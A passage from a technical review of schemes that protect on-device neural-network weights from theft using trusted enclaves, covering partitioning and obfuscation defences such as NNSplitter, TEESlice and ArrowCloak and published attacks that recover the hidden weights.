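Changing 275 of more than 11 million weights was enough to reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to chance, and the enclave's corrections fully restored it. Most of the effect comes from choosing the positions well, since changing the same number of weights at random positions lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The controller also contributes, since NNSplitter had to alter between 26 and 125 per cent more weights to do the same damage when the filters were chosen at random, depending on the model and dataset.

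These results strongly support premise 1 of the argument for split storage, but they also show how little the enclave hides. The original values carry almost no information, because a single constant can replace all of them. The model fails because NNSplitter inserted wrong values, and the secret is the location of those values. Each position among ResNet-18's 11 million weights takes 24 bits to record, so the whole secret fits in less than a kilobyte. The exposed copy contains everything else the model learned in training.

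### NNSplitter's own recovery tests

Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the exposed copy, including its architecture, but only limited training data. They reasoned that someone with plenty of data could train a competing model and would have little reason to steal one.

They first tested whether cutting back the most extreme weights would remove the damage. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the cuts began to affect normal weights, and it never reached 50 per cent. They then let the attacker fine-tune the exposed copy on 1 to 10 per cent of the original training data. With 10 per cent of the data, the accuracy of the VGG-11 model for CIFAR-10 rose from 10.78 to 48.75 per cent, a little over half its original level.

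Other ways of damaging the same model gave less protection. Zhou and colleagues reset 5,504 numbers in its normalisation layers, which rescale the values that pass between other layers. Accuracy fell to 13.77 per cent, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 59.15 per cent. Concentrating all the changes in the first layer did as much damage as NNSplitter, but that damage did not withstand fine-tuning at all. Changes confined to the last layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points even before fine-tuning.

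Three kinds of alteration therefore did similar damage but differed widely in how well an attacker could repair them. Zhou and colleagues rightly concluded that a design should spread the changes over many layers. Their tests still provide little evidence about whether the protected weights are irreplaceable, because they compare the repaired model with the original, not with what an attacker could achieve using the same 5,000 images and no exposed copy. Their attacker also has no public base model to compare with the exposed one. Other researchers tested the scheme again in 2026.

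### Language models that depend on a single weight

Some language models depend on very few weights without being designed to. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among at each step (lower is better), rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on one collection of Wikipedia text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, reduced the average accuracy only to 69.22 per cent.

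Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. It sits in an early layer and multiplies an already large value to produce an enormous one. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to what it received, so the enormous value passes through the rest of the model almost unchanged. Removing the super weight makes common words that mean little more probable. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4 per cent probability, while the top prediction without the super weight was "the", at 9 per cent. Putting back only the enormous value restored less than half of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must have other effects.

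Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, the researchers instead removed the largest weights, with no measurable effect. Size is therefore a poor guide to which weights a model depends on, and it remains uncertain how many models have a super weight.

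A similar concentration exists in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing a very small number of experts badly damages a model.

A super weight would be hard to keep secret, however. Yu and colleagues found it in the same position before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Anyone with the public base model therefore knows where the missing number belongs and probably has a good substitute for it. Even without a base model, a number stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, which is far too few to protect it. The exact value is not essential either, since Yu and colleagues increased super weights somewhat without harming the models.

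Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of two language models and kept all the others fixed. Both models fell to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, on a test with four possible answers per question. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised the smaller model's score from 60.65 to 64.18 per cent. The experiment shows that a weight's importance is a poor guide to how training will affect it. It does not show that an attacker would struggle to relearn the most important weights, because these models were intact to begin with and training could only disturb weights that were already right. An attacker would start with a broken model and could train all of its weights together.

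### Five ways of choosing, and one attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested irreplaceability directly. They reviewed 15 systems from 2018 to 2023 that divide a network between an enclave and a GPU, and found ten that suited their purpose. The others did not protect the model from theft, needed two enclaves or lost too much accuracy. The ten fell into five groups according to how they choose what to hide, and Zhang and colleagues tested one scheme from each group with the settings that its designers had proposed:

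- DarkneTZ hides the layers nearest the output, on the view that they contain what the classifier has learned about its categories. In the test, it hid the last layer.
- Serdab hides the layers nearest the input. In the test, it hid the first four.
- Magnitude hides the largest weights in every layer, here the top 1 per cent, and also performs the non-linear steps in the enclave.
- SOTER hides randomly chosen layers, here 20 per cent of them, and multiplies the others by a secret number.
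- ShadowNet performs all the non-linear steps in the enclave and leaves every table of weights outside in disguised form.

The victims were image classifiers that their owner had fine-tuned from public base models. The main results cover AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16, each trained separately on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small pictures in 100 categories), STL10 (larger pictures in ten categories) and UTKFace (photographs of faces).

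The attacker owns the device, can work out the model's architecture and has the public base model. The number of inputs the attacker can use to query the protected model is less than 1 per cent of the training set's size, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10. The model returns only a label, without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues justify this label-only assumption by pointing to 24 popular Android apps, all of which showed users only the label.

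The attacker initializes the surrogate with the victim's exposed weights, fills in the rest from the base model, and then trains it a little on the victim's answers. In the black-box baseline, the attacker has the same base model and number of queries but none of the victim's weights.

The table shows the surrogate's accuracy for one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, followed by two averages over all twelve. The first, from Zhang and colleagues, is the surrogate's accuracy divided by the baseline. The second, calculated here from their individual results, is the share of the gap between the baseline (B) and the unprotected model (V) that the attacker's surrogate (S) could still close, or (S − B) / (V − B).

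| Scheme | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Multiple of baseline | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95.91% | 4.28 | 100% |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 3.92 | 90% |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 4.03 | 90% |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 3.91 | 85% |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 3.76 | 79% |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 4.28 | 89% |
| Whole model in the enclave | 19.88% | 1.00 | 0% |

On average, an attacker facing one of these schemes kept between 79 and 90 per cent of the advantage of having the complete model. Unlike the other schemes, ShadowNet disguises weights instead of hiding them. Using the base model, the attacker recovered 95 per cent of the disguised weights.

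The published version and the 2023 preprint contain the same small inconsistencies. Their introduction gives 3.76 to 3.92 for the schemes and 4.24 for no protection, but a later passage gives 4.26 for no protection. ShadowNet's twelve individual results average 3.98 times the baseline, but the last row of the table gives 4.28. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that none of the schemes is adequate.

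The multiples also need care because they depend on the baseline, which is low here since the attacker has so few queries. Jagielski and colleagues' better-equipped attacker came within 3 points of the original on CIFAR-10. More queries would raise the baseline and shrink every multiple in the table without improving any of the schemes. On UTKFace the baseline is already between 45 and 49 per cent, so even an unprotected model scores only about twice that.

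In a few cases, a scheme worked fairly well despite its poor average. With SOTER protecting AlexNet on UTKFace, the attacker's surrogate reached 58.86 per cent, compared with 48.62 for the baseline and 90.01 for no protection. With SOTER protecting VGG16 on the same photographs, the surrogate reached 87.30 per cent. An owner who had tested only AlexNet would have overestimated SOTER's protection.

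The DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers reported that their schemes worked. According to Zhang and colleagues, the papers tested these schemes against naive attackers who did not start from a public base model. Giving the attackers such a model was enough to reverse the result.

### Why no safe share could be predicted

The obvious remedy is to put more of the model into the enclave, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks with larger hidden parts and looked for the smallest one that reduced the attacker's success to the baseline. They measured its size as a share of the model's computation, counted in multiplications and additions. They left out ShadowNet because the size of its hidden part can't be adjusted.

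For AlexNet with the layers nearest the output hidden, the enclave had to perform all the computation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44 per cent on STL10 and UTKFace. For ResNet-18, the same method required all the computation on STL10 and 37.46 per cent on UTKFace. The required share depended on both the model and the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict it without running the attacks. They considered that running them for every model an owner might want to protect would take too many resources.

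Averaged over the twelve combinations, the share that had to be hidden was 82 per cent for late layers, 91 for large weights and 95 for either early or random layers. In 35 of the 48 cases, the entire model had to be hidden. This result is somewhat coarse for large weights and random layers, because the tests had no step between hiding 90 per cent of the weights or layers and hiding all of them.

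With shares this large, there is little reason to split the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enclave on an ordinary processor computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. At that ratio, a model with 82 per cent of its computation in the enclave would run only about a fifth faster than one entirely inside it, before counting the time spent passing data between the enclave and the GPU.

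The required share also depends on what the owner wants to protect. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Hiding late layers with 16.5 per cent of the computation was enough, on average, to make this attack no better than guessing. That is a fifth of the share needed to prevent theft. DarkneTZ's choice of layers is therefore quite sensible for keeping training data private, and Zhang and colleagues regard it as the leading scheme for that purpose, but those layers are not critical to someone who wants to copy what the model can do.

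Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to training the whole model before dividing it. Training on private data changes every weight, including those that will be exposed. The exposed weights therefore contain much of what the model learned from that data, and the base model provides a rough version of the rest. Their scheme, TEESlice, divides the model first, then trains only the part that will go into the enclave.

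This diagnosis fits the data well. Under DarkneTZ, for example, the attacker received the final, privately trained weights of every layer except the last, and a few hundred answers were nearly enough to replace that layer.

### Choosing weights by how hard they are to replace

If training has changed every weight, it has not necessarily changed them all to the same extent. TensorShield, the scheme by Sun and colleagues, tries to find the weights that an attacker would miss most. It gives each tensor (a table of weights, usually belonging to one layer) a score with two factors:

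score = average contribution of its weights to reducing the training error × (1 − similarity to the public model)

TensorShield measures similarity by comparing heat maps that show which parts of a picture the private and public models rely on at that point in the network. If the maps match, the similarity is 1 and the tensor's score is zero, however important the tensor is. The first factor uses an average so that a tensor doesn't score highly just because it is large.

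TensorShield then simulates a theft. It hides the tensors with the highest scores, trains a surrogate as an attacker would, and adjusts the selection until the surrogate is at most 1 percentage point more accurate than one stolen from a fully enclosed model. To save time, it evaluates each selection by how fast the surrogate improves early in training.

The surrogates scored 1.03 times the black-box baseline across four image classifiers and four datasets. The attacker resembled the one in the benchmark, with a public base model and queries amounting to at most 1 per cent of the training data. Sun and colleagues also compared their score with an earlier one that measures only importance, and found that TensorShield needed to hide 70 per cent fewer weights on average for the same protection. This is good evidence that ranking weights by importance alone wastes enclave space on weights the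 attacker could replace.

TensorShield's result also complicates the diagnosis by Zhang and colleagues, because TensorShield divides the model after private training and still comes close to the baseline. Splitting late may be less of a problem than splitting without regard to what the attacker already has. But Sun and colleagues used the same kind of theft to choose the tensors and to test the outcome, so the figure of 1.03 shows only that the selection works against the attack they tuned it for. An attacker with more queries or a closer base model might find other weights easy to replace. The owner also has to repeat the simulation for each new model, although the shortcut reduces the work.

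*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes SecureQNN, a scheme that divides a model according to how much effort an attacker would need to build an equally accurate one.

### TBNet's two branches

*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for a design that changes the exposed weights as well as hiding others. The design replaces the original network with two parallel ones, an exposed branch in ordinary memory and a secret branch in the enclave.

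The exposed branch starts as a copy of the original model, and the secret branch has the same architecture. Both process the same input. After each layer, the exposed branch sends its result to the enclave, which adds it to the secret branch's result and passes the sum to the secret branch's next layer. The enclave sends out only the final answer, so an attacker outside never sees its intermediate results. Most of the schemes in the benchmark send intermediate results back out.

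The owner then trains both branches together, which moves part of what the exposed branch has learned into the secret one. Next, TBNet prunes the network by removing the least useful channels from both branches, 10 per cent at a time, and retraining what remains. It stops when the loss of accuracy exceeds the owner's limit. It then returns the exposed branch to its state before the last round of pruning, so that the two branches no longer have the same architecture.

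| Dataset and model | Original | TBNet | Exposed branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG18 | 91.29% | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.27% | 91.68% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG18 | 67.41% | 68.37% | 42.64% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 71.03% | 69.49% | 20.29% |

The damage, shown in the last column, varies a great deal. It is greatest for the ResNet models, partly because their exposed branches lack the shortcuts between layers that ResNets depend on.

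Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair the exposed branch by fine-tuning it on 1 to 100 per cent of the original training data. With all of the data, the exposed VGG18 branch for CIFAR-100 reached 65.59 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.37 per cent for TBNet. They conclude that the protection holds even against an attacker who has the entire training set.

The results can also be read less generously. Without the secret branch, the model lost almost 26 points, and fine-tuning on the full dataset recovered all but 3 of them. The repaired model was less than 2 points below the original, a loss many thieves would accept. But an attacker with all the training data could have trained a model without stealing anything, so the accuracy after fine-tuning on the full dataset is little guide to how much the exposed branch helped. Measuring that would require training the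 same network on the same data without the stolen weights.

Liu and colleagues also tested TBNet against a different attacker from the one in the benchmark. Their attacker used the exposed branch directly or fine-tuned it, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker replaced the hidden weights with weights from a public base model and trained the result on the victim's answers. TBNet may well resist that attack better than DarkneTZ or Serdab, because joint training and pruning have changed the exposed branch and the secret branch has no exact counterpart in a public model, but the fine-tuning tests don't show whether it does.

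Any protection TBNet provides comes from putting a nearly complete classifier in the enclave. When Liu and colleagues retrained the secret branch by itself on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.57 per cent accuracy for VGG18 and 89.41 per cent for ResNet-20, within 4 points of the original models. The exposed branch adds the last few points. Because the enclave still holds so much, the savings are modest. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, TBNet used up to 2.45 times less enclave memory than running the whole original model inside the enclave, and was at most 1.22 times faster.

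## Disguising the exposed weights

Most of the schemes in the 2024 benchmark keep some weights in the enclave and expose the rest unchanged, so their designers have to decide which weights are critical. A second family avoids that decision by having the owner disguise every large weight matrix before putting it on the GPU. The enclave holds the key to the disguise and performs the small non-linear steps.

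Such a disguise is called obfuscation, a change to the weights that the enclave can undo with little overhead during use. The model almost certainly fails without the enclave, since a disguised copy usually does no better than guessing. The security of these schemes therefore depends mainly on premise 2, that the exposed copy does not reveal the secret. Four papers published between August 2025 and September 2026 give good reason to doubt that premise.

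### Four building blocks

Suppose a layer has n inputs and n outputs, and so an n × n weight matrix W. It processes m input vectors at once, for example one for each token of a text, which form the rows of a matrix X. Computing XW takes mn² multiplications. A useful disguise must let the enclave recover XW from the GPU's result with far less work than that.

A mask made entirely of random numbers would be the safest, but removing it would also take the enclave mn² multiplications, which makes it pointless. Designers therefore use disguises with a regular structure. Zhou, Li and colleagues analysed seven published schemes and found that each uses one or more of the same four building blocks.

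| Building block | Exposed copy | What the enclave does with the GPU's result | Cost to the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S | subtracts XS | m multiplications for each non-zero entry of S |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | about 2mnr multiplications |
| Column permutation | WΠ | puts the columns back in order | copying, no arithmetic |
| Column scaling | WD | divides each column by its secret factor | mn divisions |

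S is almost all zeros. A and B are tables with n rows and r columns each, where r, the rank of the mask, is small. Π shuffles the columns of W, and D multiplies each column by its own factor.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), used earlier to explain split storage, can also illustrate the three new disguises. Its true output for the input (1, 1) is (2, 4).

- **Low-rank mask:** Let A be the column (1, 2) and B the column (3, 4). Their product ABᵀ has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so the GPU holds (5, 5) and (6, 11) and returns (11, 16). The enclave multiplies the input by A, which gives 3, and then multiplies B by 3, which gives (9, 12). Subtracting this leaves (2, 4).
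- **Column permutation:** The GPU holds (1, 2) and (3, 0) and returns (4, 2). The enclave swaps the two numbers.
- **Column scaling:** With the factors 2 and 5, the GPU holds (4, 5) and (0, 15) and returns (4, 20). The enclave divides by 2 and 5.

A low-rank mask can change every weight while adding little computation in the enclave. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a mask of rank 2 requires the enclave to do about 16,000 multiplications per input vector. A sparse mask with 16,000 entries requires about the same number but leaves 99.9 per cent of the weights unchanged.

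Counting multiplications understates the overhead of all these schemes, because data also have to travel between the GPU and the enclave. Zhou, Li and colleagues timed one block of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, under a scheme called ArrowCloak. The block took 923 milliseconds, including 6 for the GPU's computation, 390 for moving data and 461 for removing the disguise. Their prototype ran in Python and passed data through ordinary network sockets, so a better-engineered version would be faster, but the GPU's share of the time would probably still be small.

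A designer might hope to gain security by applying many of these disguises one after another. Zhou, Li and colleagues proved that every affordable combination of the four reduces to a single formula:

(W + S + ABᵀ)DΠ

Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A low-rank mask is still low-rank after being shuffled or rescaled. Stacking these disguises therefore adds nothing beyond using each one once, and an attack that defeats the formula combining all three also works against any other combination of them.

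### The designers' case for their schemes

TransLinkGuard (2024) permutes the weights of a Transformer, using a different order for each layer. The enclave rearranges each layer's output to match the next layer's order. The permuted model is meant to work only for someone who knows these orders. Nobody could find them by trial and error, since a matrix with 768 columns has more than 10^1,800 possible orders.

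SOTER (2022) scales each exposed layer by its own secret number. The enclave changes these numbers periodically, so an observer who works one out cannot keep relying on it.

The 2025 scheme TSQP is meant for quantised networks, which store weights as small integers and multiply the results by a common scale. The enclave keeps the scale secret. TSQP also trains the model to have weights unlike those of the public base model, to guard against a thief comparing the two.

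In *LoRO*, also from 2025, Xiong, Sun and colleagues report a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and an attack that exploits it. They counter it with a low-rank mask that is dense, meaning it alters every weight. To save enclave memory, LoRO builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. Xiong and colleagues measured a theft accuracy of 0.94 for LoRO and at least 3.37 for earlier schemes, apparently as multiples of the black-box baseline. They also found that LoRO multiplied the model's response time by 1.49, compared with 112 for running the whole model in the enclave.

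*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers have commonly tested schemes such as TransLinkGuard and TSQP against a thief who further trains the disguised weights. Such a thief does badly because the disguised weights are a worse starting point than the public base model. Like a test of damage, this test shows that the exposed copy is broken, but not whether someone could remove the disguise.

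### Columns that keep their direction

Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that the disguises that take little compute leave unchanged. A column of n weights can be pictured as an arrow in n-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Shuffling the columns changes the order of the arrows and scaling changes their lengths, but the direction of each arrow stays the same.

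Fine-tuning also barely changes the columns' directions, because the private model still relies on most of what the public one had learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for columns pointing in the same direction and 1 for columns at right angles. The average distance between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, while the distance to the next most similar public column was 0.80. An attacker can therefore use the public base model to identify the disguised columns, however many possible orders there are.

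The attack, ArrowMatch, assumes that the thief owns the device and has the public base model and a small amount of labelled data from the protected model, as in the 2024 benchmark. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo) on BERT, two sizes of the language model GPT-2, and ViT, a Transformer for images, using seven datasets. The surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for a model with no protection. TSQP's training for dissimilarity did not prevent the theft.

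ArrowCloak is the defence that Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It combines scaling and permutation with a mask of rank 1. Column wᵢ becomes

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

before the shuffle, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The secret arrow v is the same for the whole matrix. Adding a multiple of v turns each column away from its original direction. The enclave can undo this cheaply because it needs to multiply the input by only one extra column, v.

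Both experiments and a theoretical argument supported ArrowCloak. In the experiments, ArrowMatch gained only about 10 per cent more from the protected model than from one wholly inside the enclave. ArrowCloak also cut response time by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in an Intel enclave.

The theoretical part rested on learning with errors, the problem of solving a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The system is easy to solve without the errors, but cryptographers believe it is very hard with suitable errors, and they have built encryption and signature schemes on that belief. Wang, Dong and colleagues expressed recovering ArrowCloak's secrets as a problem of the same form, with the differences between the public and private weights as the errors. They also checked that these differences were spread widely enough and roughly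 followed a bell curve.

### Noise prepared in advance

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues attacked a different part of such systems, the random noise that hides data passing from the enclave to the GPU. If the enclave uses fresh noise r each time, it also has to compute a new correction rW, which is as much work as the original multiplication.

Saini and colleagues measured how long this would take for Llama-3-8B. The enclave would need more than 70 milliseconds per layer for a single matrix, or over 2 seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. On their test machine, the first token of an answer took 187 seconds to appear.

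The enclave can avoid this work by preparing a few noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mixing them in new random proportions for every input. With ten prepared vectors, the wait for the first token fell to 3.6 seconds. Reusing the vectors weakens the disguise, much as reusing an encryption key would, because every mixture stays within the small space that those ten vectors span, while the disguised data have 14,336 dimensions.

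Saini and colleagues assume a perfect enclave and an attacker who knows the protocol and controls everything else on the device. The attacker can also choose inputs for the enclave's masking step and see the results. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack does not use a public base model.

The researchers tested the attack on their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard, using noise prepared in advance. Recovering the secrets of one Llama-3-8B layer took about 6 minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 100 minutes. The reconstructed Llama-3-8B scored 82.34 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the enclave. Preparing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer.

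This result applies to TransLinkGuard only if it uses prepared noise. Saini and colleagues argue that any such system would need prepared noise to run a large language model at a useful speed. Their timings support this for the enclave they tested, though faster enclaves would weaken the argument.

SOTER and TSQP also reuse prepared vectors, but to check the GPU's calculations. The enclave mixes test inputs with known answers into the real data to detect tampering. Saini and colleagues could tell the test inputs from the real ones, so an attacker could falsify the real results unnoticed. This attack does not reveal any weights.

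### The mask that ArrowCloak's columns share

ArrowCloak went unbroken for about a year. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported an attack that recovers working models from the disguised weights. The attacker needs those weights and the exact public base model, but no queries to the protected model and no training data.

ArrowCloak turns each column separately but uses the same arrow v for all of them. An attacker can't find v from any single column, but the columns together contain a strong common pattern that the attacker can estimate and remove. What remains resembles the public columns closely enough to identify them.

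The attack identified 99.92 to 100 per cent of the shuffled columns in six tests, which covered classifying text and images, marking regions in medical images and generating pictures. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. For BERT, the whole attack took about 12 seconds. The evidence for image generation is weaker because the recovered models' pictures kept the main subjects but differed in details.

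The paper also explains why the theoretical argument did not show that ArrowCloak was secure. Proving that breaking ArrowCloak is at least as hard as learning with errors requires showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could be turned into a method for solving learning with errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues had only shown that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a similar form, which does not prove that they are hard to solve, because many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard one. The conversion to whole numbers also contained a scaling error, and the numbers involved depend on each other in ways that the standard problem does not allow.

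The experiments confirmed this. In BERT, the differences between public and private weights passed the statistical checks in all 73 protected layers, yet the attack identified every column.

The attack depends on having the right base model. For GPT-2, the researchers also tried an independently trained public model with the same architecture. With that model, the attack placed only 0.09 per cent of the columns correctly, and the recovered classifier was right 51.8 per cent of the time on a task with two possible answers.

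An obvious repair is to raise the rank of the mask by using many secret arrows instead of one. The table shows what happened when the researchers did this for BERT, whose columns have 768 dimensions. The last column compares the multiplications needed to remove the mask with those needed to run all the protected layers inside the enclave, using the paper's formula, which gives the ratio as the rank divided by 512.

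| Rank of the mask | Columns identified | Same answer as the original | Enclave work, compared with no GPU at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, so agreement of about 50 per cent means the recovered model did no better than guessing. The mask became this strong only when the enclave needed as much arithmetic to remove it as to do all the protected multiplications itself. When removal took half that much arithmetic, the recovered model still agreed with the original on three inputs out of four.

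### One attack on all four building blocks

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University published an attack on the combined formula. It applies to all four building blocks together and to the schemes that use only some of them.

The thief has the exact public base model and labelled data amounting to 1 per cent of the training set. The thief also records several differently disguised copies of the same weights, since a new one becomes available each time the enclave changes its key. The weakness is again that the columns keep most of their directions. A sparse mask changes too few entries to turn a column much, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of a column's many dimensions.

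Zhou, Li and colleagues tested BERT, ViT and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. ViT classified small pictures into 100 categories. The other three models each performed three text tasks, including judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives averages over these ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Building blocks | Disguised copy as it stands | Recovered surrogate |
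|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | sparse mask | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | low-rank mask | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | scaling | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | permutation | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| Combined formula | all four | 39.7% | 90.0% |

A thief with the unprotected weights scored 91.1 per cent, while the black-box baseline, a thief with only the public base model and the same labelled data, scored 62.5. The attack closed between 96 and 98 per cent of that gap. The choice of scheme made almost no difference, and even all four building blocks together lowered the thief's score by only about 1 percentage point.

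As they stood, the disguised copies averaged about 40 per cent on these ten tests, which is what random guessing would give. A designer who looked only at these scores would conclude that every scheme worked perfectly.

NNSplitter is the clearest example. Its exposed copy was 39.6 per cent accurate, but the surrogate built from that copy reached 90.5 per cent, 28 points above the black-box baseline. The damage to the exposed copy was very large, but the secret weights were easy to replace.

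In NNSplitter's tests, an attacker with ten times as large a share of the training data recovered far less, but had no public base model. The two studies used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Zhou, Li and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make these schemes weaker. The weights under the disguise stay the same, so each new key gives the attacker another disguised copy of them. In ordinary cryptography, by contrast, frequent key changes limit how much an eavesdropper can learn from any one key. SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak all change their keys during use.

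The study has several limits. Its largest model had 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. The accuracy figures come from a single run of each test. All the tasks were classification, and a model that judges film reviews correctly may have lost abilities that the task does not use. This last limit is less serious because Zhou, Li and colleagues also checked the recovered secrets directly. In three further runs with BERT on one task, they recovered at least 99 per cent of each part of the disguise that they measured. The attack had therefore reversed the disguise almost completely, rather than just training a new classifier that happened to do well.

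The attacker also had the exact public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the protected one. The results provide little evidence about a model whose owner trained it from scratch and never published an earlier version.

### A disguise that mixes columns and rows

Zhou, Li and colleagues then used their attack to design a stronger disguise. Since all the earlier schemes leave each column recognisable, the new one makes every exposed column a mixture of two original columns. It does the same to the rows, for which the enclave also has to mix the numbers in the input. The exposed copy becomes

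M₁⁻¹(W + S + ABᵀ)M₂

where M₁ and M₂ are secret mixing tables. Both the tables and their inverses consist almost entirely of zeros, so the enclave can apply and undo them cheaply. One protected block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak on the same prototype.

Against this disguise, the attack produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent over nine of the ten combinations, compared with 62.4 per cent for the black-box baseline on the same nine. On average, the exposed weights gave the thief no advantage.

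The results vary widely around the average. On one task with the smaller Qwen model, the surrogate was still almost 16 points above the baseline. For ViT it was 15 points below, because the badly recovered weights were a worse starting point than the public ones. A real thief would avoid that loss by ignoring the exposed copy and using the public model. If we therefore raise every result below the baseline to the baseline, the surrogates average 65.6 per cent, about 3 points above it. This is still much better protection than the earlier schemes gave, and some of the remaining difference may be chance.

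A more important reservation is that Zhou, Li and colleagues ran the same attack, with the same settings, against a disguise they had designed to defeat it. They acknowledge this, claim no general security for the scheme and leave attacks adapted to it for future work. ArrowCloak was in the same position in August 2025. It had reduced ArrowMatch's success almost to the baseline, but nobody had yet published an attack designed for ArrowCloak.

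### Why schemes pass their designers' tests

LoRO and ArrowCloak both came close to the black-box baseline in the papers that introduced them. In the September study, thieves facing the same disguises reached 1.45 times the baseline. The original measurements may still have been correct, because the designers tested their schemes against existing attacks, and a scheme built to stop a known attack will usually stop it. Such a test can expose a bad design, but it is weak evidence that a new design will resist someone who studies it and looks for what it leaves unchanged.

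The attacks also all exploit the regular structure that lets the enclave undo a disguise with little computation. Attempts to remove that structure have tended to remove the savings in computation too. With a fully random mask, a mask of rank 512 or fresh noise for every input, the enclave does about as much arithmetic as the protected layers require.

GroupCover, a scheme from 2024, falls between these extremes. It mixes whole groups of columns, which hides their directions better, but the enclave's work remains a fixed fraction of the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this may still not be enough, because GroupCover puts similar columns in the same group and a public base model could help an attacker guess the groups.

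*SLIM*, a newer proposal by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly describes existing schemes with security guarantees as slow and the efficient ones as insecure.

A secure disguise that adds little computation may still be possible. The attacks concern particular structures, and no one has shown that every structure an enclave can remove quickly must also reveal the weights. The mixed columns and rows of the latest scheme may be much harder to untangle than a shuffle. A valid proof linking a disguise's security to the hardness of a problem like learning with errors would be far better evidence than another successful experiment, because it would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

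Until such a proof exists, an owner who relies on obfuscation is betting on how long the disguise will last. If researchers break it, the owner can replace it on the company's machines but not on copies that thieves have already taken. Anyone who copied a model protected by ArrowCloak in August 2025 could have read, a year later, how to recover it using the right public base model.

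## Schemes that seek a firmer guarantee

The disguises described so far held until someone designed an attack against them. TEESlice and SLIP rest on arguments meant to hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet. TEESlice exposes only weights that anyone could already download. SLIP, a Microsoft scheme, has a mathematical proof about what the trusted hardware reveals. A related idea, from research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, is to decide during training which weights will learn what.

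### TEESlice exposes only public weights

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, divides the model before any private training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, extended it to language models. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Download a public model to serve as the backbone, and leave its weights as they are.
2. Attach small new pieces of network, called slices.
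3. Train only the slices on the private data. They start out fairly large so that they can learn the task well.
4. Shrink the slices for as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a chosen limit.
5. Put the slices in the enclave and the backbone on the GPU.

Owners using the earlier schemes had to attack their own models to find out how much to hide. TEESlice keeps every weight trained on private data in the enclave, whatever the size of the slices, so the owner can choose the size by measuring accuracy.

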